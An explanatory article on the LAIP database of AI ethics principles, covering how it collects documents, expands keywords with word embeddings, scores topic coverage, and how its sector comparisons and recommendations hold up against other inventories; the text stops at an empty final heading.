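# Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP): Zeng Yi's database of AI ethics principles

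## How LAIP collects AI principles and links their terms

Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) is an online database of principles for artificial intelligence, with tools for comparing different sets. Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in English-language papers), Lu Enmeng and Huangfu Cunqing built it at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its entries are public statements by companies, government bodies, learned societies and campaign groups on how people should develop and use AI. These organisations say, for example, that AI systems should be fair or that someone should answer for the harm the systems do.

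By 2018 there were dozens of statements of AI principles, which overlapped but differed. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 of them and argued that none was complete, because each had its own emphasis and left out something that another included. They therefore advised against adopting any single document as it stood and proposed combining many of them in one framework. This requires identifying when two documents deal with the same subject in different words, and most of LAIP is designed to do that.

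### Dates and makers

Zeng's team posted its paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2018, when the platform was already online. The paper then appeared at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety at the AAAI conference in Honolulu, on 27 January 2019. The workshop programme in *SafeAI 2019*, from CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, lists it among the short poster papers. The workshop volume, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019), had gone online a week earlier. Citations dated 2018 and 2019 can therefore refer to the same work. The team's web announcement, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (AI Ethics and Governance Institute, 2019), is dated 24 April 2019, about four months after the paper, so it does not mark LAIP's launch.

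All three authors gave the Institute of Automation as their affiliation. Zeng also listed the School of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University. A research centre of China's Ministry of Science and Technology supported the study. Zeng was the project's investigator, according to *Yi Zeng*, his profile page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

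The paper does not mention the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute with which Zeng later worked closely. BAAI first appears in the record in May 2019, when it released the Beijing AI Principles, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). Zeng was the lead drafter, and the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) still gave Zeng's affiliation as the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By November 2020, Zeng's lecture slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, listed both affiliations. Calling LAIP a BAAI project from the start would wrongly apply the later affiliation to 2018.

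### What went into the collection

Zeng and colleagues collected principles for governing AI in general, whether the issuer called them principles, guidelines, a code or an initiative. They looked for documents that state principles explicitly, typically item by item, and express the issuer's own values. They excluded traditional principles for robotics and detailed technical discussions, including technical standards.

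LAIP includes only the text that states each document's main points, usually the titles of the principles, plus as much comment as a reader needs to understand them. Its scores are therefore based on extracts rather than full documents. For example, the House of Lords entry is an "AI Code" from a committee report on AI in the United Kingdom, so a subject that appears only elsewhere in that report doesn't add to the entry's score.

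The 27 documents fall into three groups by type of issuer:

| Group | Number | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations | 13 | Asilomar AI Principles; IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design (general principles); the computing society ACM on algorithmic transparency and accountability; Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence; Montreal Declaration; Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative; three rules by the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI; Harmonious AI Principles; The Public Voice; The Future Society; Partnership on AI; UNI Global Union; Information Technology Industry Council |
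| Governments | 4 | Two sets from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; House of Lords; European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies |
| Industry | 10 | DeepMind; OpenAI; Google; Microsoft; Microsoft's chief executive; two sets from IBM; Sage; SAP; Sony |

Several of these organisations could have been classified differently. Zeng and colleagues group the Information Technology Industry Council, an association of technology companies, with universities and charities. They do the same with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded, according to TechNode. They put OpenAI's charter under industry, with a footnote saying that the organisation called itself "a non-profit AI research company". The paper gives no explicit rule based on either legal form or whose interests a body represents. The first kind of rule would have moved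 OpenAI out of the industry group, and the second would have moved the industry council into it.

Counting by document is just as questionable. Microsoft, IBM and the Japanese ministry each appear twice, so the ten industry documents come from eight organisations and the four government documents from three. An opinion article in *The New York Times* by the head of the Allen Institute counts as much as the general principles of IEEE, a large engineering association. Zeng and his co-authors also scored the Harmonious AI Principles without noting that their web page was on the same Institute of Automation server as Zeng's personal page. These problems don't spoil a reading list, but they matter more when the documents are averaged by group, as they were to compare what companies and governments emphasise. With only four government documents, the choice of each one determines a quarter of the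 sample.

The collection grew quickly at first. Zeng counted "at least 76" principles documents worldwide by the end of October 2020, on a slide that gives LAIP's address as its source. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a later review of such documents, drew on LAIP when the database held 90. The review's preprint first went online in June 2022, so the count of 90 may well be a year or more older than the journal article. Younas consulted the site in May 2024 and gives the last figure, "over 100", in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025).

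| Date of the figure | Documents | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 27 | Zeng and colleagues |
| End of October 2020 | at least 76 | Zeng |
| Between 2020 and 2023, probably by mid-2022 | 90 | Corrêa and colleagues |
| Published May 2025, site consulted May 2024 | over 100 | Younas |

So the list gained about 49 entries in its first 22 months and perhaps 25 or 30 in the next three and a half years. Zeng gave no inclusion rules with the figure of 76, and it is unclear whether the 2018 rules governed every later addition. The detailed scores in the 2018 paper cover only the first 27 documents.

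### From keywords to links

Zeng and colleagues began the linking by hand, drawing up ten topics and choosing keywords for each, 57 in all. A document counts as mentioning a topic if it contains any of that topic's keywords, which can be words or phrases.

| Topic | Hand-chosen keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 11 | beneficial, well-being, dignity, human right, education |
| Collaboration | 4 | collaboration, partnership, cooperation, dialogue |
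| Share | 5 | share, equal, equity, inequality |
| Fairness | 5 | fairness, justice, bias, discrimination, prejudice |
| Transparency | 7 | transparency, explainable, audit, trace, opaque |
| Privacy | 7 | privacy, personal information, informed, notice and consent |
| Security | 5 | security, cyberattack, hacks, confidential |
| Safety | 8 | safety, verification, test, human control |
| Accountability | 2 | accountability, responsibility |
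| AGI/ASI | 3 | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do most of what humans can, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) is one that exceeds them. The terms in the table determine much of what LAIP can find. The table lists eleven terms for Humanity and two for Accountability, before the next step lengthens the lists. The authors also decided which topic each term belongs to. They put "equal" and "inequality" under Share, so a clause on equal treatment counts towards Share, though many readers would look for it under Fairness.

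A fixed list of words misses documents that make the same point in other terms, so Zeng and colleagues expanded each list with word embeddings. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers. The software LAIP used, word2vec, learns these numbers by training a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers. Zeng and colleagues used a ready-made set of embeddings that Google had trained on news text.

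To measure how alike two words are, they used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows in space. For words with embeddings $a$ and $b$, each of $n$ numbers, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

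For each original keyword, the authors ranked other words by this score, highest first. They discarded the first word whose meaning clearly differed from the keyword's, along with every word below it. Finally, they added some phrases of similar meaning.

A person decides where to cut the ranking, and every word below the cut is dropped. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ranking for "fairness" was unfairness, fair, unfair, fairer, sportsmanship, impartiality. Someone who judged "sportsmanship" to be off the subject would stop there and also lose "impartiality", which is nearly a synonym. A fixed similarity threshold would have had faults too, but another team could have reproduced it. The paper does not record who made the cuts or whether two people would have chosen the same ones. It also does not explain how the authors expanded keywords of several words, such as "control the data".

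The paper prints two of the expanded lists. "Collaboration" gained collaborations, collaborative, collaboratively, collaborate, collaborates and collaborating. "Fairness" gained fair, fairer, unfair and unfairness. All of these words share a stem with their keyword, so a list of word forms would have produced them without embeddings. The two published examples therefore do not show that the method finds true synonyms, though the other lists may well contain some.

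### From a word to a score

Topic coverage is the share of the ten topics that a document mentions at least once. If $K_t$ is the expanded keyword list for topic $t$, the coverage of a document $d$ is

$$C(d)=\frac{\text{number of topics } t \text{ for which } d \text{ contains a term from } K_t}{10}\times 100\%$$

For example, an invented document might read: "AI systems must not treat applicants in an unfair way. Developers should collaborate with outside researchers. The privacy of users comes first." The hand-chosen keywords match only "privacy", so coverage is one topic in ten, or 10%. The expanded lists also contain "unfair" and "collaborate", so Fairness and Collaboration now count and coverage rises to 30%.

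Zeng and colleagues report that the expansion also significantly increased the number of topics they found in the real collection, and they conclude that it made the analysis more accurate and robust. That conclusion needs more support, because a list of loosely related words would also have found more topics. Someone would have to read the documents to check whether the added matches are correct, and the paper reports no such check.

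A single match is enough for a document to count as covering a topic, however much it says about it. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" also records how often terms appear and ranks documents by how many of the keywords they contain, which rewards detail somewhat more. It gives the example of the Harmonious AI Principles, which cover eight of the ten topics and rank joint seventh on that measure, but rank only sixteenth on keywords because they go into little detail. One document covers all ten topics. This is consistent with the claim that no document is complete, since a document can mention ten broad topics and still leave out most of what falls under them. The paper warns against reading low coverage as neglect, because an issuer may have chosen a different emphasis.

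### Where keyword matching goes wrong

Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that matching words without their context is a weakness, and they gave examples from their own collection. The clearest is "race". In the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, it refers to an arms race or a race between developers, so the passage belongs under Collaboration. In UNI Global Union's principles it appears in a list with gender and sexual orientation, so the passage belongs under Fairness. Assigning the word to either topic will therefore produce some wrong matches. "Self-improvement" is similarly ambiguous, since the Asilomar principles treat it as a dangerous trait in an advanced AI system, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks researchers to pursue it.

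Longer keywords partly solve this problem, and the published table already contains some. "Control" alone is ambiguous, so the authors entered "human control" and "control the risks" under Safety and "control the data" under Privacy. But "informed" is a Privacy keyword on its own, presumably because of informed consent, and it would also match a sentence about keeping the public informed of progress in AI.

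Issuers can mean different things by "transparency." One may want to see how a system reaches a decision to check that it is fair, while another may want to trace faults so that engineers can keep the system safe and under control. The Asilomar principles, reproduced in a resolution on the legislation database LegiScan, have separate items for two such demands. "Failure transparency" means that people can find out why a system caused harm. "Judicial transparency" means that when an autonomous system takes part in a court's decision, a competent human authority can audit its explanation. The authors found that most of the other documents take one side or mix the two. LAIP counts them all under Transparency, so two documents that score for that topic may have little in common on it.

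The coverage rule also ignores negation. A document that said "This code does not deal with privacy" would count as covering privacy because it contains the word. The IEEE principles contain a similar real case, in a passage the paper quotes for another purpose. The passage recommends that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems should not receive "rights and privileges equal to human rights". "Equal" is a hand-chosen keyword for the topic Share, so the rule, applied literally, would count the passage as covering Share even though it rejects equality for machines.

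Errors of this sort matter most when a document's whole score for a topic rests on a single word, because a reader then has to check the sentence to know whether the score is right. One false match makes little difference in a document that mentions privacy ten times. The word lists and the Google embeddings are in English, so the published method can score a Chinese or Japanese document only through an English version.

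### The platform

LAIP stores the links between documents in two standard formats for data on the web. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, records information as three-part statements: a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a statement could be that a given Asilomar principle (subject) mentions (relation) Transparency (object). OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds definitions of the kinds of things and relations, so that software can draw simple inferences from the statements. The advantage over a spreadsheet is that a program can follow links from one principle to its topic, and from there to every other principle under that topic. The 2018 paper names the two formats but does not specify the relations LAIP defines.

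At the end of 2018, visitors could search LAIP by keyword, which also matched terms with similar meanings, or by paragraph, which returned principles that resembled a given one. The paper does not explain how the resemblance between whole paragraphs was computed. By April 2019 users could list and compare documents by keyword, topic or paragraph, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute. The paragraph view is the most useful remedy for the errors above because it shows readers the wording. Two months later TechNode referred readers to LAIP for "a full list" of statements on AI principles, though the collection was selective.

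The project's stated purpose has since widened beyond linking and analysis. The current project page of the AI Ethics and Governance Institute also includes promoting AI principles and the social and technical practices that go with them. The page connects the project to "Optimizing Symbiosis", Zeng's phrase for humans, AI and nature developing in harmony. When Younas consulted the site on 30 May 2024, its title placed LAIP within a "Safe and Ethical AI (SEA) Platform Network".

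The institute still listed LAIP among its projects in June 2026, but that listing is weak evidence that the database is running. It is unclear whether the platform works today, how many documents it now holds, or which of the 2018 search functions remain.

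## What LAIP's comparisons found and how well the counts support it

The findings that people cite from LAIP come from the short 2018 paper and a few lines on Zeng's 2020 slides. In its 2019 announcement, the AI Ethics and Governance Institute called the paper's results "initial observations". The rankings of single documents are fairly reliable as descriptions. The comparisons between companies and governments are much weaker, and the paper's recommendations go well beyond what its counts support.

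### Topic coverage and the 70% figure

Zeng and colleagues ranked the 27 documents twice, once by how many of the ten topics they mention and once by how many of the keywords. The rankings are mostly similar, since eight of the top ten on keywords are also in the top ten on topics. One document mentions all ten topics, though the text of the paper doesn't name it. The principles of SAP, a German software company, rank tenth on keywords because they discuss collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety at length, but only joint fourteenth on topics. Zeng and colleagues suggest that SAP may have missed Share, Accountability and AGI/ASI. The Harmonious AI Principles cover many topics briefly, so they rank higher on topics than on keywords.

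These ranks imply some counts that the paper doesn't give. The Harmonious AI Principles came joint seventh with eight topics, so six documents must have covered nine or ten. One covered all ten, so the other five covered nine. SAP came fourteenth, the middle place among the 27 documents. If it missed only the three topics that the paper lists, then the median document covered seven of the ten topics, and the 13 documents above it, nearly half the total, covered at least eight.

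That is a problem for the paper's main claim that no document is complete. The claim can still be true, given how broad the headings are, but the topic ranking is poor evidence for it.

Zeng later used narrower headings. In the November 2020 lecture, Zeng stated that none of the documents, by then at least 76, covered more than 70% of "the concerned finer topics". This is compatible with one document covering all ten topics in 2018, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose someone divides each of the ten topics into five, so that Privacy becomes consent, data security, surveillance, access to one's own data and deletion. An invented document that mentions one of the five under every heading would score

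$$\frac{10}{10}=100\%\ \text{of the broad topics, but}\ \frac{10}{50}=20\%\ \text{of the finer ones.}$$

It would need 35 of the 50 to reach 70%.

The 2020 figure is hard to use for anything else because Zeng's slides do not list the finer topics, describe the matching method or give scores for individual documents. The finer topics may be the 57 keywords of 2018 or an entirely new list. The choice matters because adding enough narrow topics can push any document below 70%. The figure is safer to cite as a remark in a lecture than as a result that others can check.

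Zeng concluded from this incompleteness that sets of principles should "complete each other" rather than compete. Incompleteness alone doesn't establish that, because two incomplete documents can also disagree. The 2018 paper quotes some that do, or nearly do. IEEE wants AI systems always to remain subordinate to human judgement and control. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence envisages an AI that follows the society's guidelines "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". IBM says such systems will not realistically become conscious or act as independent agents. Anyone combining these three into one framework would have to choose between them, because adding missing topics would not resolve the differences.

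Zeng's team does not appear to have published a later count from LAIP, in English or Chinese. The closest work is the 2025 paper by Younas, who read the platform's keyword scheme and identified ten recurring themes. Most match the 2018 topics, but the list adds sustainability and "long-term responsibility" and has no separate entry for AGI. Younas calls this reading interpretive and gives no frequencies, yet concludes that the world's AI principles show "deep ethical convergence". The keyword scheme is weak evidence for that because LAIP's makers designed it to group different documents under common headings, so the principles would appear to converge even if the documents disagreed about what each heading requires.

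The team later moved on to comparing how AI is governed. By 2025 Zeng, Lu and Huangfu had produced an AI Governance International Evaluation Index with Younas and nine others, according to the reference list of *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

### Differences between companies, governments and academia

Zeng and colleagues also compared how often the three groups of issuers mention each topic. They showed the results in a bar chart and described only the most striking differences in the text. Dotan's overview of five such studies, *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (2021), describes more of the chart.

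| Group | Documents | Mentions more | Mentions less | Leading topics, as Dotan reads the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | Collaboration; AGI (Dotan) | Privacy, security | Humanity, collaboration, fairness, transparency, safety |
| Governments | 4 | Security | Accountability | Privacy, security, humanity |
| Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations | 13 | Humanity (Dotan) | Collaboration (Dotan) | Humanity, privacy, accountability |

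Asterisks on the chart mark differences with a p-value below 0.05 in a t-test. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The t-test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. In one common version,

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

where $\bar x$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation (how widely its documents vary) and $n$ the number of documents in it. The paper doesn't specify which version the authors used. Nor does it define "topic frequency". If that means the raw number of matching words, long documents score higher simply for being long.

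The term $s^2/n$ is large for governments because there are only four government documents. If documents vary equally in all three groups, an ordinary two-sided test would mark a difference with an asterisk only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations between companies and academia, or about 1.2 between governments and academia. The test would therefore miss many real differences involving governments, and the few it detected would tend to look bigger than they are. Word counts also often consist of several zeros and one large number, and a t-test on four such values is unreliable.

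Two of the four government documents come from the same Japanese ministry, which issued principles for AI research in 2017 and draft principles for AI use in 2018. They are probably not independent, as the t-test assumes. This matters for the one contrast reported as significant, that governments mention accountability less than academia does. That contrast also relies on only two hand-chosen keywords for accountability.

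There is also the number of tests. Comparing every pair of groups on ten topics takes 3 × 10 = 30 tests. If no real differences existed, about 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 of them would still fall below 0.05 by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%.$$

The tests are not quite independent, since each group appears in two of the three pairs, but running so many still raises the risk of chance findings. The usual remedy is a stricter significance threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0017 here. Zeng and colleagues don't mention a correction, and readers can't apply one themselves because the paper gives neither the number of tests nor exact p-values. Their text describes five contrasts, and one or two could easily be due to chance.

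The LAIP paper presents its frequencies only as charts. Publishing the counts would have let others check them. For *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues studied 13 documents from bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations, and put both the collection and their code online.

The companies' higher average for AGI shows how easily one document can affect these comparisons. Zeng and colleagues classed OpenAI's charter, which is largely about AGI, as an industry document. If a charter used the topic's keywords ten times and the other nine company documents never did, the industry average would be one mention per document, the same as if every company had mentioned the topic once. Classing OpenAI as a non-profit, in line with its own description of itself, might remove or reverse the difference.

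### The guesses about motive

The authors suggested that companies mention collaboration often because they benefit from it but have less of it than academia does, and that companies avoid privacy and security because those subjects are sensitive for them. They worded both explanations tentatively, using "may" and "maybe".

These two explanations work in opposite directions. In the first, companies talk about something because they are short of it, while in the second they keep quiet about something because they have trouble with it. Together, the two could have explained any result, including the opposite of the one found. If companies had written a lot about privacy, someone could have said that they were making up for a poor record.

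Dotan extends the "sensitive topic" explanation to governments on accountability and to academia on collaboration. Zeng and colleagues gave no motive for governments, and they thought academia had the better atmosphere for collaboration. The LAIP paper contains no test of the view that issuers leave out what embarrasses them.

### The three recommendations

Zeng and colleagues ended with three suggestions for people who write or study AI principles. The first is that academia and industry should pay more attention to safety. They wrote that governments had recognised its importance, but that many AI companies "have not taken this seriously". The claim about companies is the least well supported in the paper. They reported a difference between sectors in security, which LAIP treats as a separate topic, but none in safety. Dotan lists safety among the companies' leading topics, and Zeng and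 colleagues themselves credit SAP with discussing it extensively.

The claim also conflicts with the paper's warning, a page earlier, that low coverage may reflect a different emphasis rather than a lack of concern. If that warning applies to one document, it also applies to ten. Even a clear shortage of the word "safety" would be weak evidence of whether a company tests its products properly. The recommendation may still have been good advice in 2018, but supporting it requires evidence about what companies do.

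The second recommendation is long-term planning for AGI and ASI. The counts do support its factual premise, that most of the 27 documents did not mention the topic, though the text gives no exact number and "most" could mean as few as 14. The topic's three hand-chosen keywords are also narrow and miss some documents' views on the distant future. None of the keywords appears in the IEEE, Japanese and IBM passages above. Yet all three passages concern what advanced AI might become and how people should treat it, and IBM had evidently considered the question and dismissed it.

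Zeng and colleagues found that issuers rarely discussed AGI and argued that they should, because planning early would give a clearer view of the future and leave time to prepare for possible risks. This is a reasonable judgement about what is likely and what is worth preparing for, but the counts don't establish it. Someone who thought AGI impossible could accept every count in the paper and still reject the advice.

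The third is a move "from human-centered to harmonious" principles, which would consider humans and future AI together as "cognitive living systems". This is a value judgement, and the counts provide hardly any evidence for or against it. LAIP's Humanity topic includes the keywords "human-centered" and "human-friendly", but no topic covers harmony between humans and AI, the interests of AI systems or the natural environment, so a keyword search can find human-centred language but not the alternative. In their own reading, the authors found at least one partial exception, the Montreal Declaration, which promotes the well-being of "all sentient creatures".

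Harmony was the team's starting point as well as its conclusion. The collection already included the Harmonious AI Principles, which the team's own institute hosts, and the *Projects* page presents linking as a means to "Optimizing Symbiosis". The frequencies give readers no reason to adopt this view, though there is nothing improper in building a database to advance it.

### AGI and ASI since 2018

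The finding that most documents ignored AGI describes the situation in December 2018, and some of the change since then came from Zeng's own circle. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 had a clause on long-term planning that named both AGI and superintelligence. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which was on the institute's site in January 2023, starts from the expectation that people will very likely be able to create intelligent life at or above the human level. It adds that traditional humans will then probably no longer be "at the top of the intelligence pyramid".

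Others have since written whole works on the subject. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), by Yang, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses changing risks and ethical responses in "the age of superintelligence". Neither is a principles document in LAIP's sense, so they are evidence of wider interest but not of a change in what general principles contain.

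Research on the general documents still mostly uses the older headings. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, includes a coding form with lines for eight principles, among them privacy, accountability and sustainability. The form also has a blank line for "Other", but no line for AGI. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), which summarises earlier reviews, lists transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness as the most common principles. Neither paper shows that AGI is still missing from the documents, because coders may overlook a subject that their form doesn't list, and a ranking of the most common principles leaves out rare ones.

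A simple, direct check would be to search the hundred or more documents now in LAIP for the AGI keywords, plus a few terms such as "human-level AI", and report the share of matches by year. Nobody seems to have published such a check, so the proportion of current principles documents that address AGI or ASI is unknown.

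## Choosing between LAIP and other inventories of AI principles

The most similar alternative to LAIP is the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a searchable list from AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation. There are also one-off reviews, in which researchers gathered documents, read them and reported what they had in common. These include *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues). In *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues released MapAIE, a collection of documents for analysis by computer.

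| Collection | Documents | What it includes | Languages | Method | Output | Last update or cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 27 in 2018; over 100 by 2024 | Explicit principles for AI in general | Published method needs English text | Keywords under ten topics | Searchable site | Unclear |
| AlgorithmWatch | 167 | Frameworks for ethical automated decision-making | Several, including German, French and Italian | Labels for country, year, sector and type | Searchable list | April 2020; closed to submissions April 2024 |
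| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Institutional documents that take an ethical position on AI | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | Manual coding | Eleven principles | April 2019 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Official documents by senior staff or a range of experts | English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish | Manual coding | Eight themes | Published 2020 |
| Hagendorff | 22 (21 in some summaries) | Recent general guidelines of international relevance | No language rule reported | Comparison of guidelines | Eight themes found in at least half the documents | Preprint 2019, article 2020 |
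| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Guidelines, codes, frameworks and practical tools | English, Portuguese, French, German, Spanish | Manual coding | Seventeen principles, database | Published 2023 |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 | Final, prescriptive documents that earlier work had cited | English | Statistical text analysis | List, and code to download the texts | Published 2024 |

The details for Fjeld come from summaries by Dotan and by Corrêa and colleagues. Corrêa's and Gornet's teams count 21 documents in Hagendorff's study, while Dotan counts 22. Corrêa and colleagues report that 77% of the documents mention accountability and 68% mention transparency. These percentages fit 22 documents (17 and 15 of them), but no whole number out of 21 gives either one. Dotan's figure for privacy is 82% and *Worldwide AI Ethics* gives 77%, a difference of one document. The study may have changed between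 the 2019 preprint and the 2020 article, so a citation should specify the version.

### Which collection suits which job

MapAIE is the best place to start looking for a document in English. Gornet and colleagues began with 730 documents cited in earlier studies or lists. They dropped 53 that they could not access, 69 that were drafts or not in English, 98 that did not deal with AI and its ethics, and 74 that were not prescriptive. They published the list of the remaining 436, with code that downloads the texts, so readers can search the full wording.

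AlgorithmWatch's inventory is more useful for older documents in other European languages. AlgorithmWatch had no dedicated funding for it and failed to get outsiders to maintain it, so the list is now an archive. Some of its 167 entries are doubtful. The Internet Society's policy paper appears twice, and one entry is an advisory council that Google set up, which the inventory labels a "binding agreement".

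LAIP includes some documents that other inventories lack. Gornet and colleagues compared 83 LAIP documents with other collections and found that 33 were missing from AlgorithmWatch's inventory and 18 from their own, MapAIE. None of these collections is reliably up to date, so readers looking for principles from 2025 or 2026 will do better to check with the organizations that issued them.

LAIP's paragraph search is the most direct tool for comparing wording, if it still works. If it doesn't, the database from Corrêa and colleagues puts all the descriptions of a principle on one page. These are paraphrases, so anyone quoting a document needs to go back to the original, but comparing them can still reveal differences between documents that list the same principle. On transparency, for example, a framework from the Chinese company Tencent calls for audits and a right to know. A guide from the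 consultancy PwC mentions neither, but calls for explanations suited to each audience, from regulators to consumers.

Manual coding is a safer way to measure agreement than LAIP's keywords because people can see what a word means in its sentence. In Jobin and colleagues' study, one researcher attached 3,457 codes to passages, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles, and two researchers then grouped the codes. Five principles appeared in more than half the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. According to some, for instance, AI itself should be accountable in a human-like way, while according to others only people could be.

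*Worldwide AI Ethics* covers more than twice as many documents. One person reviewed all 200 in the final round, and the team discussed uncertain cases. This makes the coding more consistent, but no second reader independently checked the rest.

### How categories affect the results

LAIP has separate topics for safety and security. Jobin and colleagues put both under non-maleficence, along with harm and precaution, and found that principle in 60 of 84 documents. Because that figure combines these topics, readers can't use it to check LAIP's finding that companies say little about security.

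Corrêa and colleagues use a different combination, grouping reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness as one principle. It was the most common principle in company documents, appearing in 87.5% of them. This is weak evidence against the LAIP paper's complaint that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously, because a document could count by promising a reliable product without mentioning safety.

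The differences are larger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is one of LAIP's ten topics but is not among Jobin's eleven principles. Gornet and colleagues searched for "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" and found them in 7% of their documents, or about 30. This is the nearest available figure for how many AI principles documents address the subject, though it misses any that use only the term "superintelligence". Corrêa's team checked more broadly for long-term effects of AI. About 2% of their documents dealt only with those effects, and 52% covered both long-term effects and short-term problems. But the team counted job losses and environmental damage as long-term effects, so the 52% is little help in estimating how many documents address AGI.

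Counts of fairness vary even within one collection:

| Test | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, reading 84 documents | 81% |
| Gornet and colleagues, Jobin's terms for justice and fairness | 18% |
| The same 436 documents, "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias" | 48% |
| The same 436 documents, "fair" or "fairness" | 72% |

The last three rows come from the same documents and differ only in the search. Jobin's list of terms is the longest, so it should have given the highest figures. That it didn't suggests the filter required more than one match. LAIP counts a topic after a single match, which tends to produce high figures.

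The inventories also differ somewhat in how they arrived at their categories. Jobin's team developed its principles while reading the documents, whereas Zeng and colleagues fixed their topics before counting keywords. But Jobin's team also relied on the ethics literature to group its codes, and Zeng's may well have read the documents before choosing keywords. Gornet and colleagues class LAIP with the studies that found their topics in the texts.

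It matters whether an inventory's method can detect unexpected principles. Corrêa and colleagues started with a list of principles from earlier work, then added others that kept appearing, including labour rights, truthfulness and the rights of children. LAIP's hand-chosen keywords include none of these three, so its topic scores would not reveal them however often they appeared.

Classifying the issuers of documents raises the same problem. LAIP put OpenAI in industry, and the Partnership on AI and the Information Technology Industry Council outside it, while AlgorithmWatch and Jobin and colleagues both did the opposite. Repeating LAIP's comparison of sectors with either of the other inventories' labels could therefore give different results from the same texts.

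### How other researchers have used LAIP

LAIP's most substantial use has been as a source of documents. Corrêa and colleagues used LAIP and AlgorithmWatch's inventory as their two main sources. They removed duplicates, searched the web for more documents and coded everything themselves. This is a sound use of LAIP because errors in its keyword matching do not affect their results.

Jobin and colleagues cited the LAIP paper among earlier assessments of AI ethics but do not appear to have taken documents from the platform. They began with four web pages that link to AI guidelines: a resource list by Paula Boddington, a blog by Alan Winfield and two pages of the Future of Life Institute. They then searched Google and followed references. They said they used this procedure because of "the absence of a unified database" of AI ethics guidelines, although LAIP was online before they finished collecting.

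The reviews share many documents. Gornet and colleagues found that LAIP contains 32 of Jobin's documents, 21 of Fjeld's and 14 of Hagendorff's 21. When these reviews report similar principles, it is partly because they cover the same texts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of a worldwide consensus.

Gornet's team also makes the most direct criticism of LAIP in these studies. They describe it as the closest of the earlier reviews to a quantitative analysis, but warn that looking only at principles does not deal with words that have several meanings. They note that "privacy" and "fairness" may mean different things in the European Union and China. Zeng's team had already acknowledged this general problem.

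Younas's case for convergence between cultures is largely circular, because eight of the ten shared themes were in LAIP's scheme before anyone looked for convergence. Six are names of LAIP topics: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and collaboration. The other two, well-being and dignity, are keywords for the topic Humanity.

Younas partly answers this by arguing that the claim requires only that cultures recognise fairness as a question worth addressing together, even if they define it differently. This weaker claim may be true, but a list of topics cannot establish it either. That would require showing how many documents from each culture raise each question. A fairer test would have separate readers identify themes for each region without seeing LAIP's list, then compare the results.

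Younas also notes that many frameworks refer to or echo one another, and takes this as evidence of dialogue between cultures. It could equally mean that later writers copied influential early documents. Younas lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university as affiliations, as Zeng did, and worked with Zeng's team on a governance index. The circularity would be a problem whoever had written the paper, but these ties also mean that the paper is not independent support for LAIP.

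### Dotan's critique and LAIP's reply

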